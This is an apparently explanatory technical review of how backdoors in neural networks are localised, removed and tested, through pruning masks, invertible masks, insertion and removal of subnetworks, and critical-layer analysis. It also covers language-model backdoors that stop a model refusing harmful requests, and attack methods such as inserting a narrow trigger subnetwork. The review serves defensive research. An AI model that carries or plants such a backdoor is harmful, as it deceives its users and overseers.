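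By default, the method takes the 15% of neurons with the highest scores and sets to zero the 70% of their weights that moved most. If all neurons had equally many weights, this would be about a tenth of the network. Fine-tuning on clean images follows, with a penalty on large gradients that discourages the backdoor from returning. The results before and after fine-tuning are quite different:

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, original → zeroed | ASR, zeroed | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR with the gradient penalty |
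|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 91.3% → 80.9% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Faint second picture (Blend) | 93.5% → 82.7% | 0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Smooth pattern (LF) | 93.2% → 82.4% | 0% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Near-invisible pattern for each image (SSBA) | 92.9% → 83.1% | 0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Zeroing disabled all four backdoors but also lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points, so the zeroed weights were not specific to the trigger. Zeroing a random set of the same size would show how much of the fall in ASR came from general damage. The method also worked less well when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Lin and colleagues suggest that the weights of backdoor neurons then change less during unlearning. Backdoors that leave small traces in the weights are also a problem for other searches of this kind.

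### How these methods compare

Lin and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned and clean images amounting to 5% of the dataset. The column for fine-tuning alone is the most useful one for judging the masks:

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | ANP | RNP | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 95.0% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 1.3% |
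| Blend | 99.9% | 96.1% | 84.9% | 79.7% | 2.6% |
| Separate patch for each image (Input-aware) | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| LF | 99.3% | 78.4% | 55.0% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 98.3% | 2.4% | 36.4% | 98.3% | 1.3% |
| SSBA | 97.9% | 74.8% | 60.2% | 17.9% | 1.7% |
| Optimised pattern (Trojan) | 100% | 6.0% | 46.3% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 89.7% | 17.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
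| Average ASR | 97.3% | 34.8% | 36.5% | 29.3% | 2.2% |

On average, ANP did no better than fine-tuning without a mask. RNP did somewhat better but did not weaken the backdoor triggered by stripes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, RNP reduced the average ASR to 0.02%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.2% to 32.2%. In the network with the Input-aware trigger, it fell to 15.6%. An analyst who looked only at ASR would miss this damage and conclude that RNP had found the backdoor almost perfectly.

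The survey by Dunnett and colleagues is more independent, since they were not promoting their own method. In 122,236 experiments, no newer pruning method improved on the median results of Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method. Fine-Pruning removes the channels of the last convolutional layer that are least active on clean images, stops when validation accuracy drops too far, and then fine-tunes the model. ANP came close, but AWM and RNP, both designed to improve on ANP, did consistently worse than ANP. Most methods' results also varied widely between triggers, datasets and architectures, which suggests that the signs of a backdoor they rely on are specific to the settings in which they were originally tested.

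Fine-Pruning assumes that a backdoor occupies neurons with low activity on clean data. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) used a clean-label trigger to test this assumption on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons in one late layer, with clean accuracy allowed to fall by up to four points, left ASR unchanged in three combinations of dataset and network. In the others, ASR fell by at most 28 points, and the largest falls were within or not far outside the variation between seeds. The paper concludes that the trigger shares neurons with the ordinary task. The result is consistent with this conclusion, but it rules out only that the backdoor depended on the low-activity neurons in that one layer.

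In language models, the effect of pruning on a backdoor seems to depend on what the backdoor does. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested five pruning strategies at up to 90% sparsity, including removing whole attention heads and MLP layers, removing small weights, and removing weights at random. Removing heads or layers weakened backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests faster than it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the output persisted, and sometimes grew stronger as the model got worse. None of the strategies searched for the backdoor's weights, so the results show how robust a backdoor is to pruning, but only roughly where it is.

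### A mask with an inverse

With all of the masks so far, the backdoor should stop working once the selected units are removed. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) adds a second prediction. Its method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns a mask that should remove the backdoor and an inverse mask that should keep the backdoor but remove the ordinary task.

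A plain inverse would keep exactly the channels that the mask removes. This is impractical, because the network would have to split into two working halves without losing all the channels of any layer. IMS therefore learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each channel. The selection variable s decides whether either mask may remove the channel, and a decides which one does:

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s × σ(k(0.5 − a))

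inverse = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s × σ(k(a − 0.5))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and k = 20 makes that change steep. The formulas give three kinds of channel:

| a | s | Mask | Inverse | Role of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Ordinary task |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Backdoor |
| Any | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Shared |

If s ends up at 0.5, one of the two networks receives the channel at about half strength, so it helps to check how many values of s are close to 0 or 1 before treating the result as a hard mask.

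The training objective compares the outputs of the original, masked and inverse-masked networks. If q and r are two lists of class probabilities and q · r is the sum of their products, the losses are

agree = −log(q · r)

disagree = −log(1 − q · r)

With two classes, if both outputs are (0.9, 0.1), their dot product is 0.82 and the agree loss is low. If one of them is (0.1, 0.9) instead, the dot product is 0.18 and the disagree loss is low.

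IMS first uses clean images to train a and s so that the masked network's predictions match the original network's and the inverse-masked network's predictions differ from them. It then alternates between an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem finds a separate change δ for each clean image that makes the original network change its prediction and the inverse-masked network give the same new prediction. Because the inverse mask removes channels that the ordinary task needs, δ should have to act through the backdoor or the shared channels. The changed images then serve as substitutes for triggered ones.

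The outer problem updates a and s to satisfy five conditions:

- on clean images, the masked network agrees with the original;
- on changed images, the masked network still gives the original's answer to the clean image;
- on changed images, the inverse-masked network does not give that answer;
- on changed images, the inverse-masked network agrees with the original network;
- on clean images, the inverse-masked network disagrees with the original.

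A penalty with weight λ controls the selection variables s. The paper's formula for it is the average of s, which would push s towards 0 and make more channels removable. But the paper describes the penalty as a guard against excessive pruning, and in the experiments a large λ tended to leave the backdoor in place. The formula is worth checking against the published code before reimplementing the method. Depending on the dataset and architecture, between 0.2% and 13% of the selection variables fell below 0.5, so most channels were shared.

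The inverse gives stronger evidence of where the backdoor is located than pruning alone. Pruning can lower ASR by damaging the network in general, so a lower ASR doesn't show that the removed channels carried the backdoor. In the inverse, those same channels, together with the shared ones, must keep the backdoor working after the network has lost the ordinary task, which general damage would not normally produce. If pruning lowers ASR and the inverse preserves only the backdoor on real triggered inputs, the mask has separated the two behaviours at the selected channels.

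The claim is still limited because the trigger detector could lie in the shared channels, which both networks keep, while the selected channels only connect it to the target class. The objective also permits a trivial solution if the changed images all lead to the target class. An inverse-masked network that assigned every image to that class would satisfy nearly all of its conditions and have an ASR of 100%. The analyst therefore needs to measure both the inverse-masked network's ASR and how often it assigns clean images of other classes to the target. An insertion test would be a further check.

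Dunnett and colleagues do not report the inverse-masked network's ASR on real triggers, so their evidence that it retains the backdoor is indirect. In most cases, the changed images were classified as the target class more often than chance, and ASR after pruning was lower where this happened more often.

### Results of the invertible mask

As a way of removing backdoors, IMS clearly improves on earlier masks. Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of trigger, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. They report these median ASRs for different numbers of clean images per class:

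| Method | 2 images | 10 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5% | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% | 25.2% | 16.7% |
| AWM | 79.0% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| RNP | 71.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| IMS | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning, no mask) | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

AWM and RNP barely reduced clean accuracy in these tests, so their masks probably changed too little. AWM's results are especially disappointing because Chai and Chen designed it for very small amounts of clean data. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, RNP removed both the backdoor and much of the model's ability to do its ordinary task, so the settings evidently matter as much as the method.

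IMS lowered clean accuracy by a median of 17.3% of its original value with two images per class, and by 6.5% with 100 images. Recovery accuracy reached about 61% of the original clean accuracy with two images and 79% with 100. Fine-tuning with FT-SAM recovered less with two images but more with 100.

The medians hide some outright failures. With 100 clean images per class, the median ASRs for three triggers were:

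| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63.0% |
| Coarser colours (BPP) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Input-aware | 9.3% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet with larger pictures. The patch, the simplest of the three triggers, still had an ASR of 90.1% there with 10 images per class, so the paper is wrong to describe its ImageNette results for this trigger as close to those on the other datasets. Results were also less consistent for Blend and SSBA than for other triggers.

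In vision transformers trained on GTSRB, Dunnett and colleagues masked dimensions of each block's activations instead of convolutional channels. The median attack success rate was at most 6.9% for the patch and 0.1% for BPP, but between 67% and 73% for Input-aware. The Input-aware backdoor may not correspond to those dimensions, or the search may have failed to find the right ones.

The sparsity setting, λ, is a more practical worry. In a ResNet trained on GTSRB, with 10 clean images per class, the Input-aware trigger had an ASR of 1.1% at the default λ of 10, 52.1% at 15 and 87.9% at 20. The loss of clean accuracy rose only from 4.7% to 6.5%, so a defender without triggered images would have had no warning that the backdoor still worked. For WaNet, two tables in the paper give ASRs of 1.7% and 17.2% for what appears to be the same default setting. Starting the search without first training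 on clean images raised the Input-aware ASR from 1.1% to 56.1%.

Triggered inputs could still be harmful even when ASR was low after pruning. Dunnett and colleagues added further optimised changes to triggered GTSRB images, which restored the target label in 19% to 98% of cases, depending on the trigger and architecture. Part of the backdoor may have survived the mask, but optimised changes can also fool a clean network. Measuring how much survived would require the same test on a matched clean model.

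### Pruning until only the backdoor remains

In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach and pruned a network until it could no longer do the ordinary task. They built on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained by itself to the same accuracy. To find this subnetwork, or "ticket", they trained a network, deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their values at epoch 3, and trained again. They repeated this many times on data that was 1% poisoned.

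Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stayed high up to about 90% sparsity. Beyond 99%, clean accuracy fell while ASR stayed high. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a coloured patch as the trigger, a subnetwork with 0.05% of the weights had an ASR of 94.5% and a clean accuracy of 11.4%. Reaching that size takes about 34 rounds of pruning. Chen and colleagues call such a subnetwork a "winning Trojan ticket", where "Trojan" means backdoor.

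To find it without triggered test images, they fine-tuned each pruned network for ten steps on the poisoned data and compared the versions before and after:

Trojan score = (highest error on the straight line between the two) − (average error of the two)

Points on the line are weighted averages of the two sets of weights. If the two versions have errors of 0.88 and 0.60, their mean error is 0.74. If the highest error between them is 0.90, the score is 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. The subnetwork with the highest score was usually the one that kept the backdoor but lost the ordinary task. With a clean-label trigger, the highest-scoring subnetwork was the wrong one in 3 of 10 runs. On unpoisoned data, the scores showed a false peak in 2 of 10.

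Two ways of choosing weights produced these tickets, but random pruning did not. Deleting 40% per round also failed, perhaps because it removed too much at once. The choice of weights therefore matters, and not every small network trained on poisoned data becomes such a ticket.

The high ASR is harder to interpret. The ticket scores about the same as a network that assigns every image to the target class, as the short branch in Trapping and Removing did. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the ticket assigned clean images to the target class, so a partial collapse remains possible. There is some evidence against a complete collapse. When they searched for the smallest pattern that made the ticket predict the target class on clean images, the pattern was small but clearly not empty, whereas a completely collapsed network should need none.

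The study also does not locate the backdoor in the original model. The method retrained the remaining weights on triggered examples after every round, so the final subnetwork could have learned parts of the backdoor that the original had stored elsewhere. The study does give an upper bound on how many weights a simple backdoor needs, provided that the ticket has not collapsed. Chen and colleagues infer from the effects of fine-tuning that the pattern of remaining connections encodes most of the backdoor, but the values of the weights seem to matter too, because fine-tuning lowered ASR without changing that pattern.

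Tickets were more useful for reconstructing triggers. A search starting from random noise images produced a pattern with an ASR of 48.0% when run on the full network and one with 99.6% when run on the ticket. For WaNet, both searches failed until Chen and colleagues switched off the random noise normally used in its training. Finding the ticket also requires the poisoned training data and many rounds of training, so an analyst who has only the finished model can't use this method.

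### Protecting the neurons of the ordinary task

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the neurons that the ordinary task needs and weakens the rest, without searching for the backdoor itself. For each clean image, it works backwards from the output to assign every neuron a share of the responsibility for the prediction. Neurons in the top quarter of a layer get grade 2, those in the next quarter grade 1, and the others grade 0. The method combines the grades first within each class and then across classes, keeping a neuron's highest grade.

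About 30% of neurons usually get grade 2, too few to preserve accuracy. The method therefore adds randomly chosen grade 1 neurons until the critical set holds 60% of the network. It repeats the random choice and keeps the set with the best clean accuracy. The 60% figure comes from earlier pruning work unrelated to backdoors. A larger set might keep the backdoor, and a smaller one would reduce accuracy on the ordinary task.

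The model then trains on clean images with the outputs of all other neurons switched off. In a final stage, two networks share their feature-extracting weights but have separate classification layers. One network uses only the masked weights, the other uses all of them, and each learns partly from the other's predictions. During this stage, the mask gradually changes size and takes in more weights.

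With clean images equal to 10% of the training data, the results were:

| Dataset | Kinds of backdoor | Average ASR, CL-Guard | Highest ASR, CL-Guard | Average ASR, FT-SAM | Average ASR, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 2.6% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 81.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 2.1% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 67.2% |

Average clean accuracy after CL-Guard was 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on Tiny ImageNet, where the backdoored networks had started at 56% to 58%.

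The figures for ANP show how unreliable such comparisons are. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report an ASR of 86.2% after ANP, while Lin and colleagues report 5.9%. Both tests used the same architecture, poisoning rate and benchmark software, and ANP had more clean data in the test where it failed.

CL-Guard's low ASRs do not show that the backdoor was in the non-critical neurons. Xiao and colleagues expect trigger neurons to score low on clean images, but acknowledge that some may score high for the target class and enter the critical set. Replacing the critical set with randomly chosen neurons weakened the defence and made accuracy harder to restore, though they suggest that even this version may help the model forget the backdoor. Keeping fewer weights in the final network generally made the defence less effective, with exceptions such as Blend, so much of the fall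 in ASR probably comes from retraining on clean images rather than from deleting the right weights.

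## Testing a subnetwork by inserting and removing it

Many pruning methods retrain the network after masking it, so a fall in ASR may have little to do with the weights they masked. Insertion and removal tests need no retraining. The analyst takes two finished models with the same architecture, a backdoored one (the donor) and a clean one (the host), and builds a hybrid in which each weight comes from one model or the other. If a hard mask m selects the subnetwork, the two possible hybrids are

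inserted = θ_host + m * (θ_donor − θ_host)

removed = θ_donor + m * (θ_host − θ_donor)

The insertion test copies the selected weights from the donor into the host and checks whether ASR rises. The removal test resets the same weights in the donor to the host's values and checks whether ASR falls.

Removing m gives the same hybrid as inserting 1 − m, since both have the host's weights inside m and the donor's weights outside it. A removal test on a small subnetwork is therefore also an insertion test on everything else. When Khilar restored the early-layer weights that held a trace of the trigger, ASR stayed at 0.97, so the other changes from fine-tuning were enough to produce the backdoor in the base model.

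### The tests on two weights

In the two-weight classifier, the score is a c + b t, and a positive score means label +1, which is also the backdoor's label. A triggered input with c = −1 therefore scores b − a. Suppose the donor has weights (2, 5) and the mask selects b:

| Model | Weights (a, b) | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Backdoor works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (2, 5) | −2 | 3 | Yes |
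| Donor with b reset to 0 | (2, 0) | −2 | −2 | No |
| Host (2.4, 0) with b = 5 inserted | (2.4, 5) | −2.4 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Host (6, 0) with b = 5 inserted | (6, 5) | −6 | −1 | No |

In both hosts, the inserted weight makes the trigger raise the score by 5. In the host with a = 6, the clean feature counts for more, and an increase of 5 is not enough to overcome it. A failed insertion therefore doesn't prove that the subnetwork lacks the backdoor. Comparing the scores of the same input with and without the trigger can reveal an effect that is too weak to change the label.

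The choice of host can also distort the removal test. If the analyst resets the donor's a from 2 to 6, the weights become (6, 5) and the backdoor stops working. The weight a then looks necessary, although it does not respond to the trigger.

Inserting only part of the difference shows how much of it the backdoor needs. The analyst uses the hybrid θ_host + λ m * (θ_donor − θ_host), raises λ from 0 to 1, and records the value at which the backdoor appears. In the host with a = 2.4, the backdoor appears once λ exceeds 0.48. A subnetwork that works only when λ is close to 1 has little margin and may fail in a slightly different host.

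Now suppose the donor has a = 2 and two trigger weights, each equal to 4. A triggered input with c = −1 scores −2 + 4 + 4 = 6. Removing either trigger weight leaves a score of 2, so the backdoor still works and neither weight is necessary on its own. Removing both leaves −2, and the backdoor fails. Inserting either weight is sufficient in the host with a = 2.4, where the score is 1.6, but the host with a = 6 needs both.

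The results of the two tests have to be read together:

| Does removal lower ASR? | Does insertion raise ASR? | Likely explanation | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The subnetwork carries the backdoor, and the donor has no adequate substitute | Check clean accuracy and how often clean inputs get the backdoor's label |
| Yes | No | The subnetwork holds only part of the backdoor, the host outweighs it, or removal damaged the donor | Insert a larger subnetwork, compare scores and remove random weights |
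| No | Yes | Other weights in the donor can also produce the backdoor | Remove several candidate subnetworks together |
| No | No | The subnetwork is unrelated, or is an incomplete part of a backdoor with substitutes elsewhere | Compare scores and test larger subnetworks |

The result in the first row is strong evidence only if removing the subnetwork also preserves the model's performance on its ordinary task. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports that removing a sparse circuit from a backdoored language model did preserve this performance.

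### Resetting a weight and deleting it

Many pruning studies remove a weight by setting it to zero instead of to its clean value. Suppose a weight is 3.0 in the clean model and 3.5 in the backdoored one. Resetting it to 3.0 undoes only the change of 0.5, while setting it to zero also removes the 3.0 that the ordinary task may use. Setting weights to zero is therefore more likely to damage the model in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

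Deletion can still be informative, because it can reveal the role of weights that poisoning did not change. Suppose the trigger passes through an existing filter before reaching b, so that the score is a c + b d t. Pretraining set the filter weight d to 1, and poisoning raised b from 0 to 5. Resetting d has no effect, because poisoning left it at 1, but deleting d disables the backdoor. A reset indicates which weights learned the trigger, while deletion also picks up unchanged weights that the network uses to compute the response.

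Inserting b alone works in this example because the host already has the filter. A successful insertion therefore shows only that the transferred weights are sufficient in that host. They may contain only part of the trigger detector, and the smaller the transferred subnetwork, the more likely the host already contains the rest.

### Grafting ordinary skills

The most detailed work on insertion concerns ordinary skills. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call the method grafting. Their host is a pretrained language model, and their donor is the same model after fine-tuning on a task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They search for a small mask that minimises the task loss of the hybrid:

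min over m of L(m * θ_donor + (1 − m) * θ_host)

The search starts from the 0.001% of weights that changed most during fine-tuning. It then adjusts the mask by gradient descent for 100 steps while keeping the weights fixed.

With the larger of two training-set sizes, grafts of at most 0.01% of RoBERTa-base's roughly 100 million weights (fewer than 8,500) kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on each of 12 tasks. The measure was F1 score on two tasks and accuracy on the others. Average performance fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on tasks with one input sentence and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks with two. With 64-shot training sets, some grafts kept only about 93%. GPT-2 needed grafts of about 0.05% of its weights.

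Dividing a graft's accuracy by the fine-tuned model's accuracy overstates how much the graft preserves, because guessing already gives 50% on a two-way task. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, a ratio of 96%. Counting only improvement over 50%, the graft kept about 91% of the fine-tuned model's gain. The two models also disagreed on about 11% of the test inputs, so the graft did not reproduce everything the fine-tuned model had learned.

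Panigrahi and colleagues use a better measure when they compare several tasks. They divide the graft's improvement over the pretrained model by the fine-tuned model's improvement. The equivalent for a backdoor is

transferred share = (ASR_inserted − ASR_host) / (ASR_donor − ASR_host)

If the host has an ASR of 2%, the donor 98% and the hybrid 74%, the transferred share is 75%. The measure is useful only when the donor's ASR is well above the host's.

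Several comparisons indicate that the choice of weights matters. At small sizes, the learned masks did much better than random masks or masks of the weights that had moved most. Masks restricted to biases also did badly. Setting all weights outside the mask to zero failed even when the mask covered 90% of the network, so the tiny grafts depend on the pretrained weights around them, much as b depended on the filter d.

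The optimiser used for fine-tuning also matters. Most of the experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW instead, they found no small graft that performed well on a single task, probably because AdamW rescales each weight's update, which spreads the changes over more weights. Adding a penalty on the total size of the weight changes restored the small grafts. If an analyst cannot find a small subnetwork that transfers a backdoor, the way the model was trained may be the reason.

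In models that learned eight tasks together, the grafts stayed small even with AdamW, and the masks for different tasks overlapped little. A graft for one task mostly helped that task and a few similar ones. A model fine-tuned on poisoned data also learns two behaviours together, so backdoors might separate in the same way, but these experiments did not include any backdoors.

This kind of search optimises the mask to make the hybrid perform well, so the insertion test can succeed partly because the mask was fitted to the search examples. The analyst needs new triggered inputs for the test, and should also check that the same search with a clean donor finds no mask with a high ASR. The removal test is more independent evidence because the search did not optimise for it.

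### Substituting whole layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, applied both tests to backdoors, one layer at a time. They trained a clean model until it converged, then continued training a copy on poisoned data. The backdoored donor thus started from the clean host, which makes the two models' layers more likely to be compatible. Their procedure has three steps:

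1. Replace each layer of the donor in turn with the host's layer and record how far ASR falls.
2. Rank the layers by this fall.
3. Copy the donor's layers into the host in that order until the hybrid has at least 95% of the donor's ASR.

The copied layers are called "backdoor-critical". In a five-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, only the weights of the first fully connected layer were critical. Resetting any other layer left the attack success rate (ASR) high. Copying the first fully connected layer alone into the clean model transferred the backdoor, while copying all the other layers did not.

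Going by the layer sizes listed in the paper, the critical layer holds about 98% of the network's weights, because it connects every position in the final feature maps to 128 neurons. The experiment therefore suggests that the learned change is probably not in the convolutional layers or the output layer, but it does not narrow the location to a small part of the network.

In ResNet-18, a much larger network, the number of critical layers depended on the trigger:

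| Trigger | Critical layers in ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 9% |
| Dynamic pattern made by a generator network | 41% (17 layers) |
| Photo filter applied to the whole image | 7% (3 layers) |

The paper counts each array of weights as a layer, so a convolution and the normalisation that follows it count separately. The final layer was critical for all three shapes of fixed pattern tested, but not for the photo filter. It was also not critical in BERT and DistilBERT, two language models trained to classify sentences.

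The number of critical layers also varied with the learning rate and the length of training. In ResNet-18, at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from 7 to 10 as training on poisoned data increased from 20 to 50 epochs. At 0.1, it was 4 or 5 throughout. Repeated runs with different starting weights mostly identified the same layers. In the five-layer network, moving the trigger to another part of the image did not change the result.

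The ranking can miss important layers when they can replace each other. In the example with two trigger weights of 4, removing either one leaves the backdoor working. If the weights were in different layers, neither layer would show a fall in ASR, so both would rank the same as unrelated layers. The procedure might then copy several unrelated layers before reaching a useful one, and label them all critical. An analyst can check for this by removing each copied layer from the final set and measuring the hybrid again. The procedure chooses layers only by ASR, so clean accuracy needs a separate check.

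Zhuang and colleagues compared the critical layers with an equal number of randomly chosen non-critical layers, but only in federated learning. Some participants submitted models in which one of these two sets came from a backdoored model. In VGG-19, the shared model's attack success rate was 83.9% with the critical layers and 3.4% with the random ones; in ResNet-18, it was 89.9% and 46.5%.

The server accepted nearly all submissions of both kinds, so rejection does not explain the difference. The ResNet-18 result suggests that the non-critical layers could also carry much of the backdoor. This is weaker evidence than a direct insertion test, because training and averaging continued for many rounds and the rest of the network could adapt.

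Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, used almost the same procedure and found that copying layers from the backdoored model into the clean one often lowered both clean accuracy and ASR. They attribute this to a mismatch between the features the copied layers were trained on and those the clean model produces, although they did not test this explanation separately. An insertion can therefore fail even when the copied layers contain the learned part of the backdoor.

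Further training can repair such a mismatch, but if the inserted layers are trained on triggered examples, the hybrid could learn the backdoor during the repair. A high ASR would then no longer show that the copied weights contained the backdoor. If a repair is necessary, it should use only clean examples, and the analyst should give the same extra training to the untouched host and to a hybrid with random layers.

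Foroughi and colleagues also found that the critical layers generally stayed the same during federated training. In the earlier results, however, when Zhuang and colleagues identified the layers only in the first round and used them throughout, the attack success rate was just 37.9%. A location found at one stage of training should be tested again before it is applied to a later version of the model.

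Some defences use the removal operation without testing whether the removed weights hold the backdoor. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the five layers on which participants' updates disagree most in direction. In updates it classifies as malicious, it replaces those layers with the corresponding layers from a similar trusted participant. ASR stayed below 2.1% in all experiments, but the defence also filters participants and gives the repaired updates less weight in the average, so the low ASR may not come from the replacement alone. To test the location, one would replace five randomly chosen layers instead and leave everything else unchanged.

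### A narrow subnetwork can be enough

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a small subnetwork can be enough to create a backdoor. They trained a narrow subnetwork separately to detect a trigger, then inserted it into clean image classifiers. In VGG-16, the subnetwork was one channel wide and made up less than 0.05% of the network. On CIFAR-10, one VGG-16 model with the inserted subnetwork reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and lost only 0.02 percentage points of clean accuracy.

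That host was the best of ten. Results for all the hosts show how much the choice matters:

| Host architecture | Median ASR | Median loss of clean accuracy | Range over ten hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.24 points | 0.02 to 0.74 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.7% | 0.64 points | 0.05 to 1.04 |
| ResNet-110 | 99.7% | 3.45 points | 1.4 to 65.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.7% | 9.37 points | 5.9 to 19.3 |

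The attack success rate was above 99% in every host network, but clean accuracy in one ResNet-110 fell from 93.3% to 27.9%. The inserted subnetwork replaces existing weights, and a narrow network has fewer it can do without. The drop also depends on where the subnetwork is inserted. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.1 points across ten random positions in one VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

Before insertion, the CIFAR-10 hosts had ASRs of 9.3% to 10.0%, as one would expect if the calculation included images that truly belong to the target class. A host's ASR is therefore worth measuring even when the host is known to be clean.

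The experiment shows that a narrow subnetwork can carry a backdoor, but not that ordinary poisoning creates such a subnetwork. Qi and colleagues designed theirs to work separately from the rest of the host and to produce a large output when the trigger is present. In the two-weight example, this is like inserting b = 20, which would succeed even in the host with a = 6. In ordinary poisoning, b grows together with a, and its growth slows once the model fits the triggered examples. A learned trigger detector may therefore be much weaker than the inserted one and may share more weights with the ordinary task.

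### Running an extracted subnetwork by itself

Another test of sufficiency runs the subnetwork alone, without inserting it into a host. Luo and Chow (2024) did this in *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* with subnetworks extracted from backdoored models. In their setting, participants use backdoors as watermarks to prove that they helped train a shared model. The server looks for these backdoors so that it can confine them to artificial images.

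To choose the units, they used Lin and colleagues' score, which measures how far a unit's weights move while the model unlearns the clean task. They copied the highest-scoring 20% of units in each layer into a narrower network of the same design. A connection is kept only if the units at both ends are copied, so the narrower network has about 4% of the original weights in a typical layer (0.2 × 0.2).

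In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the extracted networks assigned an average of 99.98% of triggered images to the target class and had a clean accuracy of 14.6%. As with the winning Trojan tickets, a network that assigns every image to the target class would score about the same, so these numbers alone don't show that the backdoor was separated from the ordinary task.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the subnetworks kept information about the trigger. Luo and Chow searched the subnetworks for input patterns that produce the target class and recovered patterns resembling the original triggers. The search continued over many rounds of training, so this result does not come from a single extracted network.

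Extraction is also an easier test to pass than insertion, because the extracted network may keep few of the ordinary-task weights that counteract the trigger. In the two-weight classifier, extracting b is the same as setting a to zero. Even b = 0.1 would then give triggered inputs a positive score and produce an ASR of 100%, although the same weight would fail in the host, where a = 2.4. A subnetwork with a high ASR after extraction therefore still needs an insertion test.

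### Controls

A convincing pair of tests needs at least these controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random masks of equal size in the same layers | Any change of that size would have the same effect |
| A donor fine-tuned without triggered examples | Mixing two models raises ASR by itself |
| Several hosts and training seeds | The result depends on one unusually favourable model |
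| Normalisation statistics from the host, from the donor and recomputed | Mismatched statistics cause the result |
| Unrelated triggers | The hybrid responds to any unusual pattern |

Random masks should select the same number of weights in each layer as the mask under test. A stricter control also matches the size of the transferred change, ‖m * (θ_donor − θ_host)‖. Without this match, most random masks may select weights that barely differ between the two models, and their failure would be little evidence of where the backdoor is located. The probability that the tested mask has a higher ASR than all of 99 random masks by chance is 1%, provided the analyst did not choose the mask using the same test inputs.

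Removal tests also need random masks for comparison, to separate an effect on the backdoor from general damage to the model. Masks made from the weights that changed most are a stricter comparison, because they test whether the search found anything that simply ranking weights by how much they changed would miss.

The clean donor should be a matched clean model, whose weights the analyst inserts into the host with the same mask. The attack success rate (ASR) should stay close to the host's original level, and any loss of clean accuracy shows the harm done by combining the two models. A clean donor also helps to interpret removal. If resetting the chosen weights harms the clean donor's performance on its ordinary task as much as the backdoored donor's, those weights contain ordinary learning too.

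Hosts should start from the same weights as the donor, but they can differ in the order of the training examples and the length of training. The experiment also needs several donors, because inserting weights from one donor into ten hosts does not show that poisoning usually puts the backdoor in the same place.

Normalisation statistics need a separate check because a mask over trainable weights leaves them out. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each channel. During testing, it computes

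output = γ × (input − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where γ and β are trainable, and a small constant normally prevents division by zero. Suppose an inserted filter gives a triggered image a value of 6, with γ = 1 and β = −1. With the donor's mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, the output is 1.5. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 from the host, it is −0.5, which the following ReLU turns into zero. The insertion fails although all the selected weights are present.

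When Luo and Chow extracted convolutional channels, they also kept the corresponding channels of the normalisation layers. In an insertion test, the analyst can run the hybrid separately with the host's statistics, with the donor's statistics for the transferred channels, and with statistics recomputed on clean images. The recomputation should exclude triggered images, which could shift the statistics. The analyst can also copy the donor's statistics without its weights to check whether the statistics alone change the model's predictions.

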